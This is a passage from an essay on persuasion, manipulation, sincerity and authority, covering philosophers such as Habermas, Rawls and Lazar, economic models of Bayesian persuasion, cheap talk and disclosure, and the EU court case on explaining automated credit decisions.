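It is also unclear what the careerist has done wrong. Mills says that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", which suggests that he treats people as machines. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators use other people's ability to act on reasons to serve their own ends. But he thinks they do this by getting people to do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason, and the careful voter does neither. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right, and the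 careerist does not seem to infringe any right of the careful voter's by telling her the truth about maternity wards. The careerist may have a fault of character that is a good reason not to trust her, without having wronged this voter.

### Honest arguments that intrude

George Tsai's *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014) argues that a person can also care about the truth, give only good reasons and still treat a listener badly. Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good, and most philosophers had contrasted it with rational persuasion. Tsai thinks someone may offer reasons because he doesn't trust the listener to find or weigh the evidence herself, and may intrude on her thinking before she has had a chance to do so.

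Suppose the careful voter is pregnant and deciding whether to give birth at home. Her brother sends her a new study every morning. The studies are sound, he believes them, and he wants the best for her and the baby. She had planned to read about it at the weekend and talk to her midwife. By Friday he has gone through all the considerations for her, and he plainly thought she would get it wrong.

He hasn't manipulated her, at least on the theories above. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also doesn't count it as manipulation when someone keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has every right to decide for herself and has said they are unwelcome. But Tsai's point means that sincerity and good reasons don't settle whether one person has respected another's right to make up her own mind. It doesn't make all unrequested advice wrong. If the brother had discovered a serious danger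 that she could not have known about, he should have told her at once. The point also matters to the theory of authority, because an official who keeps explaining his decision to people after they have understood it may be treating their disagreement as a failure to understand.

### What a speaker claims by speaking

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas would describe the careerist by starting from a distinction between two kinds of action, rather than from a theory of manipulation. In communicative action, as he explains in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), people try to reach an understanding and coordinate their plans on that basis. In strategic action, a person aims at success and influences others by whatever means will bring it about. Strategic action can be open, as when a union threatens to strike and everyone knows what it is doing. It is concealed when at least one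 person acts strategically but lets the others believe that everybody is trying to reach an understanding. Habermas calls this manipulation if she does it deliberately, and systematically distorted communication if she deceives herself as well as the others.

In Habermas's view, the others can be deceived about something definite, because people who speak to reach an understanding make three claims at once. When Green says the government should keep the wards open, she claims that closing them costs lives (truth), that the government ought to prevent this (rightness), and that she means what she says (sincerity). A listener can challenge any of these. Habermas thinks listeners can reasonably accept what someone says without hearing the whole argument, because the speaker has committed herself to backing up her claims if they ask. This is close to Friedrich's idea that authority rests on reasons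 a speaker could give.

Friedrich did not separate the three claims, though, and speakers have to support them in different ways. Green can argue for her claims about lives and about the government's duty, but she can't show that she is sincere by arguing, since an insincere person could give the same arguments. She can only show it by how she behaves afterwards, and voters will see that when she writes her first budget.

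In Habermas's terms, the careful voter can be right about the wards and still have a complaint because Green's claims to truth and rightness were good but her claim to sincerity was not. On this account, the careerist is in the same position if her listeners thought she was trying to reach an understanding with them. She concealed nothing if they took her for the political equivalent of a barrister.

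The distinction is less clear when people have both aims. A doctor who recommends a vaccine wants the parents to understand the evidence and to agree. Habermas can allow this as long as she wants their agreement to depend on whether they find her reasons good. But she may not know whether she cares more about their understanding or their agreement until they refuse.

### Arguing from premises one does not share

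Sincerity seems to rule out arguing from beliefs that one doesn't hold. Gorin's example of what can go wrong is a presidential candidate called Jones, who needs the votes of religious conservatives. Jones keeps quoting Scripture to support his policies, although he is very sceptical about God and the Bible. He gives the voters reasons they accept and lets them think that he accepts those reasons too.

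Jones could have made nearly the same speech honestly. In the essay that sets out his criterion of reciprocity, Rawls allows reasoning from conjecture, in which a person argues from what she takes to be other people's basic beliefs, religious or secular, and tries to show them that these beliefs allow them to accept a reasonable political view. Rawls insists that the conjecture be sincere and not manipulative. The speaker must explain openly what she is doing and say that she does not assert the premises herself.

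Suppose Green had told a church audience that she was not a believer, but that if people are stewards of creation, as the audience believes, they have a reason to care about emissions. Admitting that she doesn't share their faith would keep her honest, and it would also give the audience a reason to check her reading with someone who knows the Bible better. If they thought she was a believer, they might take her word for what stewardship requires. They lose nothing by checking if her argument is good.

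She might also have lost the election, of course, and that is why candidates like Jones don't add the disclaimer.

The political theorist Keith Dowding proposes ideal conditions for persuasion in a democracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they prohibit persuaders from appealing to reasons they do not accept. Taken literally, that would stop Green from speaking to the church audience in this way, even with a disclaimer. That seems too strict, because she is telling people what she thinks follows from their beliefs, not passing off a bad reason as a good one, and they can see that she might be wrong.

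Philosophers also dispute whether whole laws need sincere justification. If public justification only requires that each citizen have a sufficient reason by her own standards, as Gerald Gaus held, a Catholic and an atheist could support the same law, each for a reason the other rejects. Jonathan Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), doubts that either could sincerely regard the law as justified to the other, because each thinks the other's reason is mistaken. Gaus's defenders can answer that the atheist may sincerely believe that the Catholic has reasoned well from her faith. This answer is plausible if "justified" means that the law is reasonable for her to accept, but Quong is right if it means that good reasons support the law.

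Others think that insincerity may even do some good. The political theorist Jon Elster wrote of the civilising force of hypocrisy, meaning that people who have to argue in public give reasons that appeal to everyone's interests, and may then have to act on them. The careerist, for example, has no interest in rural mothers, but she keeps their wards open because she promised to.

The case for requiring sincerity is stronger when a speaker asks for authority than when she argues for a particular conclusion. The careful voter can judge the case for the wards without knowing anything about Green. But her vote also gives Green power over decisions nobody has discussed yet. A war or an epidemic may begin in the second year, and she can't tell from the campaign arguments what Green would do about it. Her best clue is the kinds of reasons Green acts on, and Green has misled her about those. The farmers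 in the arbitration needed the same clue about their arbitrator, but only for an afternoon.

Green may still have the right to govern, even though people commonly think that manipulation makes consent invalid, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. If every insincere campaign cancelled the result of an election, few governments would have any authority, and voters who disliked a law could always say that somebody had misled them. Elections also get some of their authority from fair procedures, which Green did not break.

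A sincerity condition that took account of all this would require speakers to believe the reasons they offer or to say openly that the reasons are not their own. Believers in a cause could satisfy it, and so could an unbeliever who cites Scripture with a disclaimer, or a barrister, but Jones and Gorin's Green could not. Speakers could still want to win, and the condition would not require them to list all their motives, which no one could do.

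### Four tests

Nobody can read Green's mind, so it would help to have signs of manipulation that other people could look for. The theories suggest four.

If manipulation is hidden influence, one can test for it by asking whether the influence would survive if the speaker disclosed her aim. Green's would survive in part. The careful voter would still believe that the wards should stay open, but many people would no longer vote for Green. The test fails with Janice's father, whose aim was already obvious. It also wrongly flags some harmless influence. If a man talks to a friend about football to take her mind off her upcoming driving test, telling her his aim would probably stop it from working. Shlomo Cohen might call this manipulation, since he counts many ways of easing people's insecurities as manipulation, but he thinks there is nothing wrong with most of them. Disclosure could also end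 Green's influence through a voter's own mistake, if he learned about her pollsters and decided in disgust that maternity wards must be useless.

Gorin and Klenk's work suggests testing a speaker by asking whether she would withdraw a reason once someone had refuted it. An honest speaker wants people to be convinced for good reasons, so she should stop using an argument when she learns it is unsound, even if the audience still likes it. Ross kept his plan to ask the census question as he lost one rationale after another, which counted against him. But a careful manipulator will also withdraw a refuted argument if reporters are watching, because it has stopped working. The test would reveal more when only the speaker has noticed the flaw, but then nobody else can see whether she passes. Some honest people also fail the test. A man who sincerely believes his town's water is poisoned may cite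 a discredited laboratory report for years because he doesn't accept that anyone has discredited it.

The theories about bypassing and subverting reason focus instead on whether the listener responds to the merits of the argument. An experiment can measure this, unlike the speaker's motives. One could show her a version with worse figures and see whether she becomes less convinced. Green's careful voter would pass this test easily, and her brother might not. But the woman whose new friend was preparing her for a lie also responded to the merits of everything he told her, which is how he won her trust. The test is also unfair to legitimate authority. A farmer who accepts the arbitrator's map because of his record would fail it, since she would have accepted a different line just as readily.

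A final test of manipulation is whether the speaker left contrary reasons available. Green doesn't mention the main argument for closing small wards, which is that their staff deliver too few babies to stay in practice. But her opponents are free to make it, and the careful voter may come across it when she looks up the figures. If Green had bribed the newspapers not to print it, that would be good evidence that she did not want people to judge for themselves. The test is hard to apply because every speaker leaves things out. A geography teacher doesn't manipulate her class by failing to present the case for a flat earth. The test can also miss manipulation that withholds no information. Dr Rasmussin told his patient that 10 per cent of people do not survive the treatment, and she could have worked out for herself that 90 per cent do.

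## The prosecutor, the biased adviser and the seller: learning from someone with other aims

Listeners often know what a speaker wants, even when they know little else about his mind. Jurors know that the prosecutor wants a conviction, and shoppers know that the salesman wants a sale. Economists have built mathematical models of how much listeners can learn from such speakers. Kamenica (2019), who reviews part of this work, defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, which is narrower than the ordinary sense of the word. He assumes that listeners understand how the information was produced and draw the right conclusions from it. A speaker can't trick such listeners, but he can still get them to do much of what he wants.

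How much someone with other aims can get from persuading you depends on what he is free to say. In the three best-known models, a prosecutor chooses what to investigate but must report what he finds, an adviser may say anything, and a seller may keep quiet but may not lie. Frechette (2017) presents a laboratory experiment that treats all three as versions of one game. A sender learns the colour of a ball and sends a message to a receiver, who has to guess it. The versions differ in whether the sender can lie and in how firmly a plan announced beforehand binds him.

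### An investigation designed to convict

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor and a judge who both initially think a defendant is 30 per cent likely to be guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent person as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50 per cent. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses which witnesses to call and which tests to order, but the law requires him to report the results in full.

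Suppose there are 100 such defendants. If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits them all, because each of them is probably innocent. If he finds out the whole truth about everyone, she convicts the 30 who are guilty. He gets more than 30 convictions by finding out only part of the truth.

If every culprit left blood at the scene, of a type that three in seven people share, a blood-type test will match all 30 guilty defendants. It will also match three-sevenths of the 70 innocent ones, or another 30. The judge sees 60 matches, works out that half of them are guilty, and convicts all 60. She acquits the other 40, who are all innocent. The prosecutor doesn't order a DNA test, because it would have distinguished the 30 guilty defendants from the 30 innocent ones who also matched.

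No other investigation would get the prosecutor more than 60 convictions on average, because the judge will convict a group of defendants only if at least half of them are guilty, and only 30 defendants in total are guilty.

The judge knows that he chose the test to get convictions, but this doesn't help her, because a match really does raise the chance of guilt from 30 to 50 per cent, and a mismatch lowers it to zero. Since 60 per cent of defendants match, her average belief after the test is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as before it. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this equality is the only restriction that her perfect reasoning places on the prosecutor. He can't make her more suspicious of defendants on average, but he can concentrate her suspicion on 60 in every 100, so that it just reaches the level at which she convicts. She becomes certain that the other 40 are innocent, which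 loses him no convictions because she would have acquitted them anyway.

The test also doesn't help the judge. Without it, she acquits everyone and is right 70 times out of 100. With it, she is right about the 40 she acquits and about 30 of the 60 she convicts, so she is still right 70 times. She has learned something true about every defendant, but she still makes 30 mistakes, now by convicting innocent people instead of acquitting guilty ones.

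Most people would want a stricter judge. If she convicted only when she was at least 90 per cent sure, the prosecutor would need a test that wrongly matched no more than about 3 of the 70 innocent defendants, and he would win about 33 convictions. A high standard of proof therefore changes the evidence that reaches the judge as well as what she does with it. Even a judge who thought convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty were equally bad would gain by committing to the 90 per cent standard in advance, since she would then be right about 97 times out of 100.

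The prosecutor succeeds partly because he has to tell the truth. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite *Brady v. Maryland*, in which the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused. They also mention drug trials, which researchers must register before enrolling patients if they want to publish in a major medical journal. A company that has registered a trial can't quietly change its design after seeing the results, but it still decides which trial to run. Its published figures may all be correct even though it chose the question that suited it best. The prosecutor can likewise choose a question that suits him and report the answer truthfully. He cares no more about the judge's understanding than the careerist cared about rural mothers, but he hides nothing from her, so under some theories of manipulation he isn't manipulating her.

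### A fire chief who wants a little more

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) describes an adviser who, unlike the prosecutor, has no duty to tell the truth. He knows something the listener does not and may say whatever he likes about it. Economists call this "cheap talk", because he faces no penalty for what he says and the listener cannot check it.

Suppose a mayor has to set the fire brigade's budget. The right amount is somewhere between nothing and $1 million, and as far as she knows, every amount in that range is equally likely. The fire chief knows the right amount. The mayor wants to spend exactly that amount, while the chief always wants $100,000 more. For both of them, the harm grows with the square of the distance from their preferred figure, so missing it by $200,000 is four times as bad as missing it by $100,000. In millions of dollars, the chief's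 bias, *b*, is 0.1.

If the mayor believed any figure she was given, the chief would add $100,000 to the true figure. If she expected this and took $100,000 off, he would add $200,000, and so on, so she can't rely on any exact figure he gives.

Vaguer words can still inform the mayor. Suppose the chief says only "low" or "high", and the line between them is at *x*. When the mayor hears "low", she knows that the right amount is between 0 and *x*, so she spends *x*/2. When she hears "high", she spends (1 + *x*)/2. If the right amount is exactly *x*, the chief must be indifferent between these two budgets, because otherwise he would use the wrong word when the amount was slightly to one side of the line. He wants *x* + *b* in that case, so *x* + *b* must be halfway between the two budgets, which is *x*/2 + 1/4. This gives *x* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

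At a bias of 0.1, the line falls at 0.3. The mayor spends $150,000 if the chief says "low" and $650,000 if he says "high". When the brigade needs $250,000, the chief wants $350,000, which is closer to $150,000 than to $650,000, so it is in his own interest to tell the truth and say "low". At a bias of 0.25, the line falls at zero, so he would never say "low", and the mayor learns nothing from hearing "high". She also learns nothing from him at any larger bias.

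In *Lecture 4*, Wolitzky (2024) gives the rule for more than two words. The chief has to be indifferent at every dividing line, so each range of amounts is 4*b* wider than the one below it. If the lowest range has width *d*, the *N* ranges have widths *d*, *d* + 4*b*, *d* + 8*b* and so on, which add up to *Nd* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*. This total must equal 1 because the ranges cover the whole scale. As *d* must be more than zero, 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* must be less than 1.

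The chief can convey three meanings only if 12*b* is less than 1, so with a bias of 0.1 he can convey at most two. Even if he wanted only $10,000 too much, he could convey at most seven. Crawford and Sobel proved that communication takes this form in a much wider class of cases. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in part of the proof, and the theorem stands.

Because the ranges widen towards the top, the chief is most informative when he asks for little. With a bias of $10,000, his lowest message narrows the amount to a range about $23,000 wide, and his highest to one about $263,000 wide. Similarly, people readily believe a heating engineer who tells them they don't need a new boiler.

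The chief's bias hurts him too. If he could bind himself to tell the truth, the mayor would always spend the right amount, which is $100,000 less than the chief wants. The chief would prefer that to the much larger gaps that result from reports of "low" and "high". But once he knows the right amount, he wants to exaggerate it, and the mayor knows this. The chief can't make himself credible in the way the law makes the prosecutor credible.

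The mayor could also let the chief set the budget. If she ignores him and always spends $500,000, she misses the right amount by $250,000 on average. If she hears "low" or "high" from him and then decides, she misses by $145,000 on average. If he decides, she overspends by $100,000 every time. She therefore does better to obey him than to take his advice, even though she knows he is biased. Raz's normal justification thesis seems to imply that the chief has authority over her. Raz could object that the chief partly serves himself, though most of the chief's figure reflects what the town needs. If the chief instead wanted $300,000 too much, she would do better to ignore him.

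The mayor might also learn more from the chief by asking his deputy separately. Wolitzky describes a version of the model with two advisers, in which the listener follows their advice when they agree and otherwise does something both would hate. If the mayor threatened to assume the worst and spend nothing whenever their figures differed, neither could gain by being the only one to exaggerate. The chief and his deputy could get around this by agreeing beforehand to inflate their figures by the same amount.

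Cheap talk can also be useful when a speaker is biased about one thing but not about another. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller wants a sale and doesn't care which good he sells. The value to the buyer of each good, and of buying nothing, could be anything from 0 to 1. If the seller says nothing, she expects either good to be worth 1/2 and buys half the time. Both gain if he tells her which is better, because she then expects that good to be worth 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers, and buys two-thirds of the time.

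A shop assistant who would call any coat warm may still give a useful answer if asked which of two coats is warmer. Wolitzky questions how robust this result is. Even a slight preference for selling one of the coats might determine the assistant's answer.

### Why a seller might disclose everything

The fire chief's advice becomes useless once his bias reaches $250,000. An apple seller who always wants the highest possible price, however few apples he has, has a greater conflict of interest with his listener, yet in a well-known model he ends up telling her everything.

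*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a box that can hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows how many there are, but the buyer can't look inside until she has paid. The seller may label the box with the exact number, write "at least three apples", or leave it blank. He may not write anything false, because the buyer will count the apples at home and can hold him to the label.

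Suppose all sellers leave their boxes blank. Buyers then expect an average of 50 apples and pay for that many. Any seller with more than 50 would earn more by labelling the box. Once those sellers have done so, a blank box contains between 0 and 50 apples, so buyers pay for only 25. Now every seller with more than 25 has a reason to label, and this continues until only the empty boxes are blank. In the same way, buyers read "at least six apples" as exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven".

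Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gets the same result for a salesman with several pieces of information about his product. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman leaves out is as bad as it could be, so the salesman gains nothing by leaving anything out. Grossman was partly interested in whether the law should force sellers to disclose what they know. If buyers reason like this and can easily check what sellers say, a law against lying is enough.

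The apple seller is no more honest than the fire chief, and his aims are further from his listener's, but she can rely on what he tells her because she can check it. When a speaker and a listener have different aims, a reason the listener can test for herself is still useful to her, even though the speaker's bare assertions are worthless, at least on the subject where their aims differ.

This partly supports Friedrich, who thought that reasons could justify authority without anyone stating them. Similarly, the buyer doesn't have to count the apples before she pays, as long as she could catch the seller in a lie. But the reasons have to be ones that someone could check. The fire chief could produce a reasoned elaboration of any budget, citing call-out times and worn hoses. If the mayor couldn't verify any of it, she would learn no more than she would from "low" or "high".

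Silence also counts against a speaker more than it did in Friedrich's theory. A speaker who could easily give a good reason, and would gain by it, usually does. If the policeman on the doorstep could get in by mentioning a burglar and doesn't, the householder should start to doubt that there is one. The arbitrator's silence wouldn't justify a similar doubt, because he gains nothing by convincing the farmers.

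The apple seller's predicament suggests a way to help the judge. The prosecutor got 60 convictions only because he controlled all the evidence. Suppose defendants could order DNA tests themselves and show her the results. The 30 innocent people with the wrong blood type would all do so, and she would acquit them. She would convict only the 30 guilty people, even though the prosecutor had not changed his investigation.

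### When silence is safe

In practice, people often withhold bad news. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) was puzzled that company managers withhold information such as annual earnings forecasts. Releasing a forecast would change the share price but not the firm's future earnings, so the firm has no commercial secret to protect. By Grossman's reasoning, investors should assume the worst about a silent manager, so managers should publish every forecast except the worst possible one.

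Dye's explanation is that investors don't know whether the manager has a forecast. Some managers say nothing because they don't have one, so others can withhold theirs without investors knowing.

Suppose there are 90 sellers, and 10 of them can't label their boxes because they never counted their apples. Their boxes hold 50 apples on average. If every seller who knows they have more than 25 apples labels the box, a quarter of the other 80 stay silent, which is 20 sellers with an average of 12.5 apples each. The 30 blank boxes then contain 10 × 50 + 20 × 12.5 = 750 apples, or 25 each, so buyers will pay for 25 apples in a blank box. A seller with 24 is therefore better off staying silent and a seller with 26 is better off labeling the box, so the process that led sellers to label their boxes in Grossman's example stops at 25 apples.

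Only one seller in nine is ignorant, but that is enough to let a quarter of the informed sellers hide what they know. Buyers still get what they pay for on average, so they aren't fooled. The 10 sellers who honestly don't know lose out, because they receive the price of 25 apples for boxes that hold twice as many on average. Writing "I haven't counted" wouldn't help them, because sellers who have counted could write it too.

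Disclosure also fails when the listener can't understand what the speaker could tell her. Grossman gives the example of a doctor whose contributions to the study of ulcers are real, but who might have to put a patient through four years of medical school to explain them. He could tell her that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, but a bad doctor could say that too. Nor can she infer from his silence about his research that he is a bad doctor, since he has no practical way to explain it to her. Even his best reasons therefore give her no more grounds to trust him than a bare assertion would.

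More often, listeners could understand any one of the facts but don't have time for all of them. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of what the salesman knows, and shows that the salesman may then report just the facts that favour him most. Suppose ten critics have reviewed a restaurant, and the owner has room in his window for three of the reviews, all of them genuine and open to anyone to look up. If the critics' marks are spread evenly from 0 to 100, they average about 50, but the best three average about 82.

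A customer who reasons perfectly still learns something from the reviews in the window. She knows that the owner chose the best three, so none of the other seven critics gave a higher mark than the lowest one on display. But she has to know that there were seven others. If a hundred critics had reviewed the restaurant, the best three marks would average about 98, and she couldn't tell whether the restaurant was wonderful or just reviewed very often. Checking each of a speaker's reasons confirms that it is true but doesn't show how the speaker chose it.

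When explaining is too difficult, a speaker can sometimes back his word with money. Grossman suggests that a lawyer might charge $1,000 if he loses and $10,000 if he wins, and that a doctor might give a guarantee against the illness coming back. A bad lawyer would find such terms expensive, so the client doesn't need to follow the lawyer's account of his previous cases. This works only if people can later see whether things turned out well, so it wouldn't help the farmers' arbitrator.

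### Imperfect listeners and changing aims

Unlike the judge, the mayor and the apple buyer, real buyers make mistakes, which can cost them a lot. Suppose a trusting buyer pays for 50 apples whenever a box is blank, because that is the average for all boxes. Every seller with fewer than 50 will leave his box blank, and she will get 25 apples on average for the price of 50. A law requiring labels would help her, though Grossman's sceptical buyers don't need one.

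But trusting the fire chief can also benefit the mayor. If she believed every figure he gave her, he would add $100,000 and she would spend it. The result is the same as if she let him set the budget, and it is better for her than what she gets by listening with perfect suspicion. Her trust would be dangerous if the chief were greedier.

The fire chief may also be more honest than the model allows. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) cites experiments suggesting that people dislike lying, and studies speakers who lose something by lying. A chief who felt bad about giving a false figure might exaggerate less, and the mayor could then learn more from him than she could from "low" or "high".

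The prosecutor needs to know a great deal about the judge, because his test brings her exactly to the point at which she is willing to convict. If she had privately started from 29 per cent instead of 30, a matching blood type would leave her just under 49 per cent sure, and she would acquit all 100 defendants. A sensible prosecutor would run a somewhat more accurate test to be safe. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study the case in which speaker and listener start from different beliefs. The speaker again persuades by choosing the test, as when a drug company decides which animal studies to run first.

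In all these models, what people want stays the same. The mayor wants the right amount for the fire brigade, and nothing the chief says can change her idea of what a fire brigade is for. A real chief might take her to see a burnt-out house and convince her that the town should aim for safety rather than economy. His extra $100,000 might then become the right amount by her own values. He may have helped her see something important or taken advantage of her feelings, but the model can't distinguish these, because it doesn't allow values to change. Friedrich's reasoned elaboration was supposed to cover ends as well as means, so the models cover only part of it.

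They also leave out arguments, meaning reasoning from facts the listener already has. Someone who reasons perfectly has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what she knows, so she would learn nothing from a proof. Ordinary people learn a great deal from proofs, including those given by people they have no reason to trust. If the fire chief shows the mayor that her own figures add up to $640,000 and not $460,000, his wish for a bigger budget doesn't matter, because she can redo the sum herself. But if he gives her two hundred pages of actuarial mathematics, she is in the same position as the patient with the ulcer.

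## The refused phone contract and the explanation owed for it

Most people who apply for credit couldn't follow the mathematics behind the decision, and the company may not want to show it to them. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. Yet the score that the firm gave the woman, whom the court papers call CK, showed that her credit was very good. The firm told her that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting".

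The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to give CK this information. The firm objected that its method was a trade secret, but in 2019 a federal court ruled against it. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the firm had done enough, although it had told CK nothing new since the ruling. CK went back to court, and the Viennese court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, what exactly the firm owed her. The Court of Justice answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

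### What the firm had to tell her

The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the firm used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the case from the Court of Justice of the European Union, adds that she must be able to understand how the firm used them. The firm could not just give her a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation, because neither would be short and clear enough. It also could not claim that its method was too complicated to explain. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the firm might say that she would have got the contract if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one.

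The explanation is mainly meant to let CK contest the decision. If the firm has the wrong date for her move, she can correct it. If the date is right, she can argue that a year at one address is weak evidence of whether someone will pay €10 a month. Telling her about the address does not justify the decision, but she now knows that the firm would have to justify relying on it.

The Court required an explanation of the principles "actually applied", much as Chief Justice Roberts did on the census question. The firm has to explain how it reached the bad result that lost CK the contract, and why that result differed from the good one it showed her. A sensible account of a score that nobody used would not be enough.

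The Viennese court had worried about how CK could tell whether the firm's account was true. If she couldn't check it, any company could give false information and her right would be worthless. The court's expert thought she should get the formula, the value the firm had assigned her on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could see whether the same rule had produced them all.

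The Court of Justice did not go that far. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the material to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the customer may see. Austria could no longer apply its general rule that trade secrets override the right of access. But a judge may still learn more of the firm's reasons than CK does. Friedrich's rejected job candidate had a similar problem, since only the board's superiors could ask it for reasons. CK is better off because an outsider can check the firm's reasons on her behalf.

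### Article 86 after the 2026 changes

CK would have had a weaker claim under the GDPR if an employee had looked at her score and then made the decision himself. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) points out that fully automated decisions are relatively rare, because most systems only make recommendations. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills this gap by giving people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that this right applies even when a human makes the decision based on the system's output, and that the organisation using the system, not its developer, must give the explanation.

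Article 86 covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. According to Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, these include judging whether people are creditworthy. The right was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that summer the EU's Digital Omnibus package changed the timetable. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or education, to meet the obligations in the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that the general date of 2 August 2026 still stands.

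People therefore appear to have had this right since August 2026. But the postponed sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so a lender might argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027. This argument is fairly weak, since the list of high-risk uses already exists and, as the law firm Reed Smith notes, the Omnibus did not change the list's substance. In practice, the lender may have a better excuse, because the developer's duty to supply the information needed for an explanation is also postponed. The lender may therefore owe its customers an explanation before the developer has to give it that information.

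### An explanation owed to everyone

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that people need explanations to know whether those who have power over them hold and use it properly. This reason would apply to CK even if the firm's assessment of her was correct and a full explanation would only have confirmed it, leaving her nothing to contest.

Lazar defines power as the ability to shape the prospects, options and attitudes of people who cannot do the same in return. Such power exposes people to wrongful interference, puts some of them above others and leaves a society less in control of its own affairs. A good enough result may outweigh these objections, but Lazar thinks a "moral residue" remains. To answer the objections, the powerful must also use their power in the right way, which he calls procedural legitimacy, and have a right to use it,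 which he calls proper authority.

Suppose a city uses a scoring system to allocate its council flats, and the flats always go to the families who need them most. The result is good, but procedural legitimacy also requires the city to keep within its powers and apply rules that people know in advance. It must let a refused family see the evidence and answer it, and somebody must be able to overrule or replace the officials. Proper authority requires that the people who decide what counts as need have democratic authorisation. If a software company decided this without that authorisation, it would have no right to choose the families, even if the flats went to those who needed them most.

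Lazar then argues that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to tell whether power over them meets both standards. Residents can't hold officials to the rules unless they can find out whether the officials follow them. Authorisation also resembles consent. People can't properly consent without knowing what they are consenting to, and they can't withdraw consent if they don't know it is still in force.

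Lazar imagines a town that deputises 100 litter constables, using a computer that picks them secretly and keeps no record. The next day, one of them tells a passer-by to pick up litter she did not drop, and he has no way to show he is a constable. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give him any authority over her.

Lazar concludes from this that those who govern must be able to explain how they reach their decisions and who makes them. Proving that the city's flats go to the neediest families would not be enough, because residents still couldn't tell whether officials had followed the rules, or whose rules they were. Lazar adds that a family who rightly missed out on a flat might have no complaint about the lack of explanation, but everyone else would, because they all share a right to determine who holds power and how.

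Lazar therefore thinks that the city owes its explanations mainly to the political community, and only secondarily to the family it refused. The city need not explain every decision, as long as it could if asked. Friedrich also allowed reasons to go unstated, but he asked for reasons that support a decision, while Lazar asks for an account of how the decision was made and who was entitled to make it.

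The constable may be a weaker example than Lazar thinks. If the town later found a forgotten copy of the list, it would be natural to say that the man had been a constable all along, though nobody could blame the passer-by for ignoring him. His case may show only that people need evidence of authority before they can be expected to obey it. That claim is enough for most of Lazar's purposes, since a city that never gave its residents such evidence could hardly complain if they disobeyed.

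It is less clear whether Lazar's argument helps CK. He counts credit decisions among the ways companies exercise power through AI, but he reserves these duties for high-stakes power used to govern, meaning to set and enforce the norms an institution works by. A phone company hardly governs anybody by turning down a customer. A credit-rating firm comes closer if most of a country's landlords, lenders and phone companies follow its scores.

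### Good reasons for a system nobody can explain

Lazar's demand is hard to meet when the system is a machine-learning model that weighs millions of relations between variables. Even its designers may not know why it gave one applicant a worse score than another. Afterwards, they can run a second program that approximates the model. Tajouri and colleagues describe one that makes slight changes to an applicant's data, records the model's output for each version and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula roughly describes how the model treats people very like that applicant, but it may be a poor guide to how the model treats anyone else.

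Critics call such approximations rationalisations. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic and colleagues (2026) respond by defending justification instead of explanation. They argue that an effective explanation would have to supply motivating reasons, which these programs cannot do, while an effective justification needs only normative reasons. They conclude that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

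This is similar to Justice Thomas's view that an adequate reason for the census question should have been enough, and in one way it is more plausible. Ross presumably had a real reason that he didn't disclose, whereas a credit model has no motives, so there may be no hidden reason to discover. If a bank can show that its model uses accurate data, predicts defaults better than its loan officers did and does not discriminate, it has good reasons to use the model, whatever happens inside it. The people who built and bought the model do have motives, and they can explain them.

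But a good reason for using a model may not help defend a particular refusal. Suppose the loan officers were right about 85 of every 100 applicants and the model is right about 95. The bank should probably switch to the model, but the model's accuracy doesn't help an applicant among the other five show that it was wrong about her. The farmers also had to accept their arbitrator's mistakes, but they had chosen him, whereas CK had not chosen Dun & Bradstreet. Lazar would add that the model's accuracy does not give anyone a right to run it.

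Tajouri and colleagues think people need both an explanation and a justification. They describe a model that estimates the chance of default for an applicant with a low income, a stable job and two recent defaults. It starts at 0.4, adds 0.3 for the defaults and 0.2 for the income, and subtracts 0.1 for the job. The total of 0.8 is above the bank's limit, so the bank refuses the loan. The applicant now knows what counted against him, but not why the bank set its limit there, or why a low income should count so heavily against someone who wants to borrow very little.

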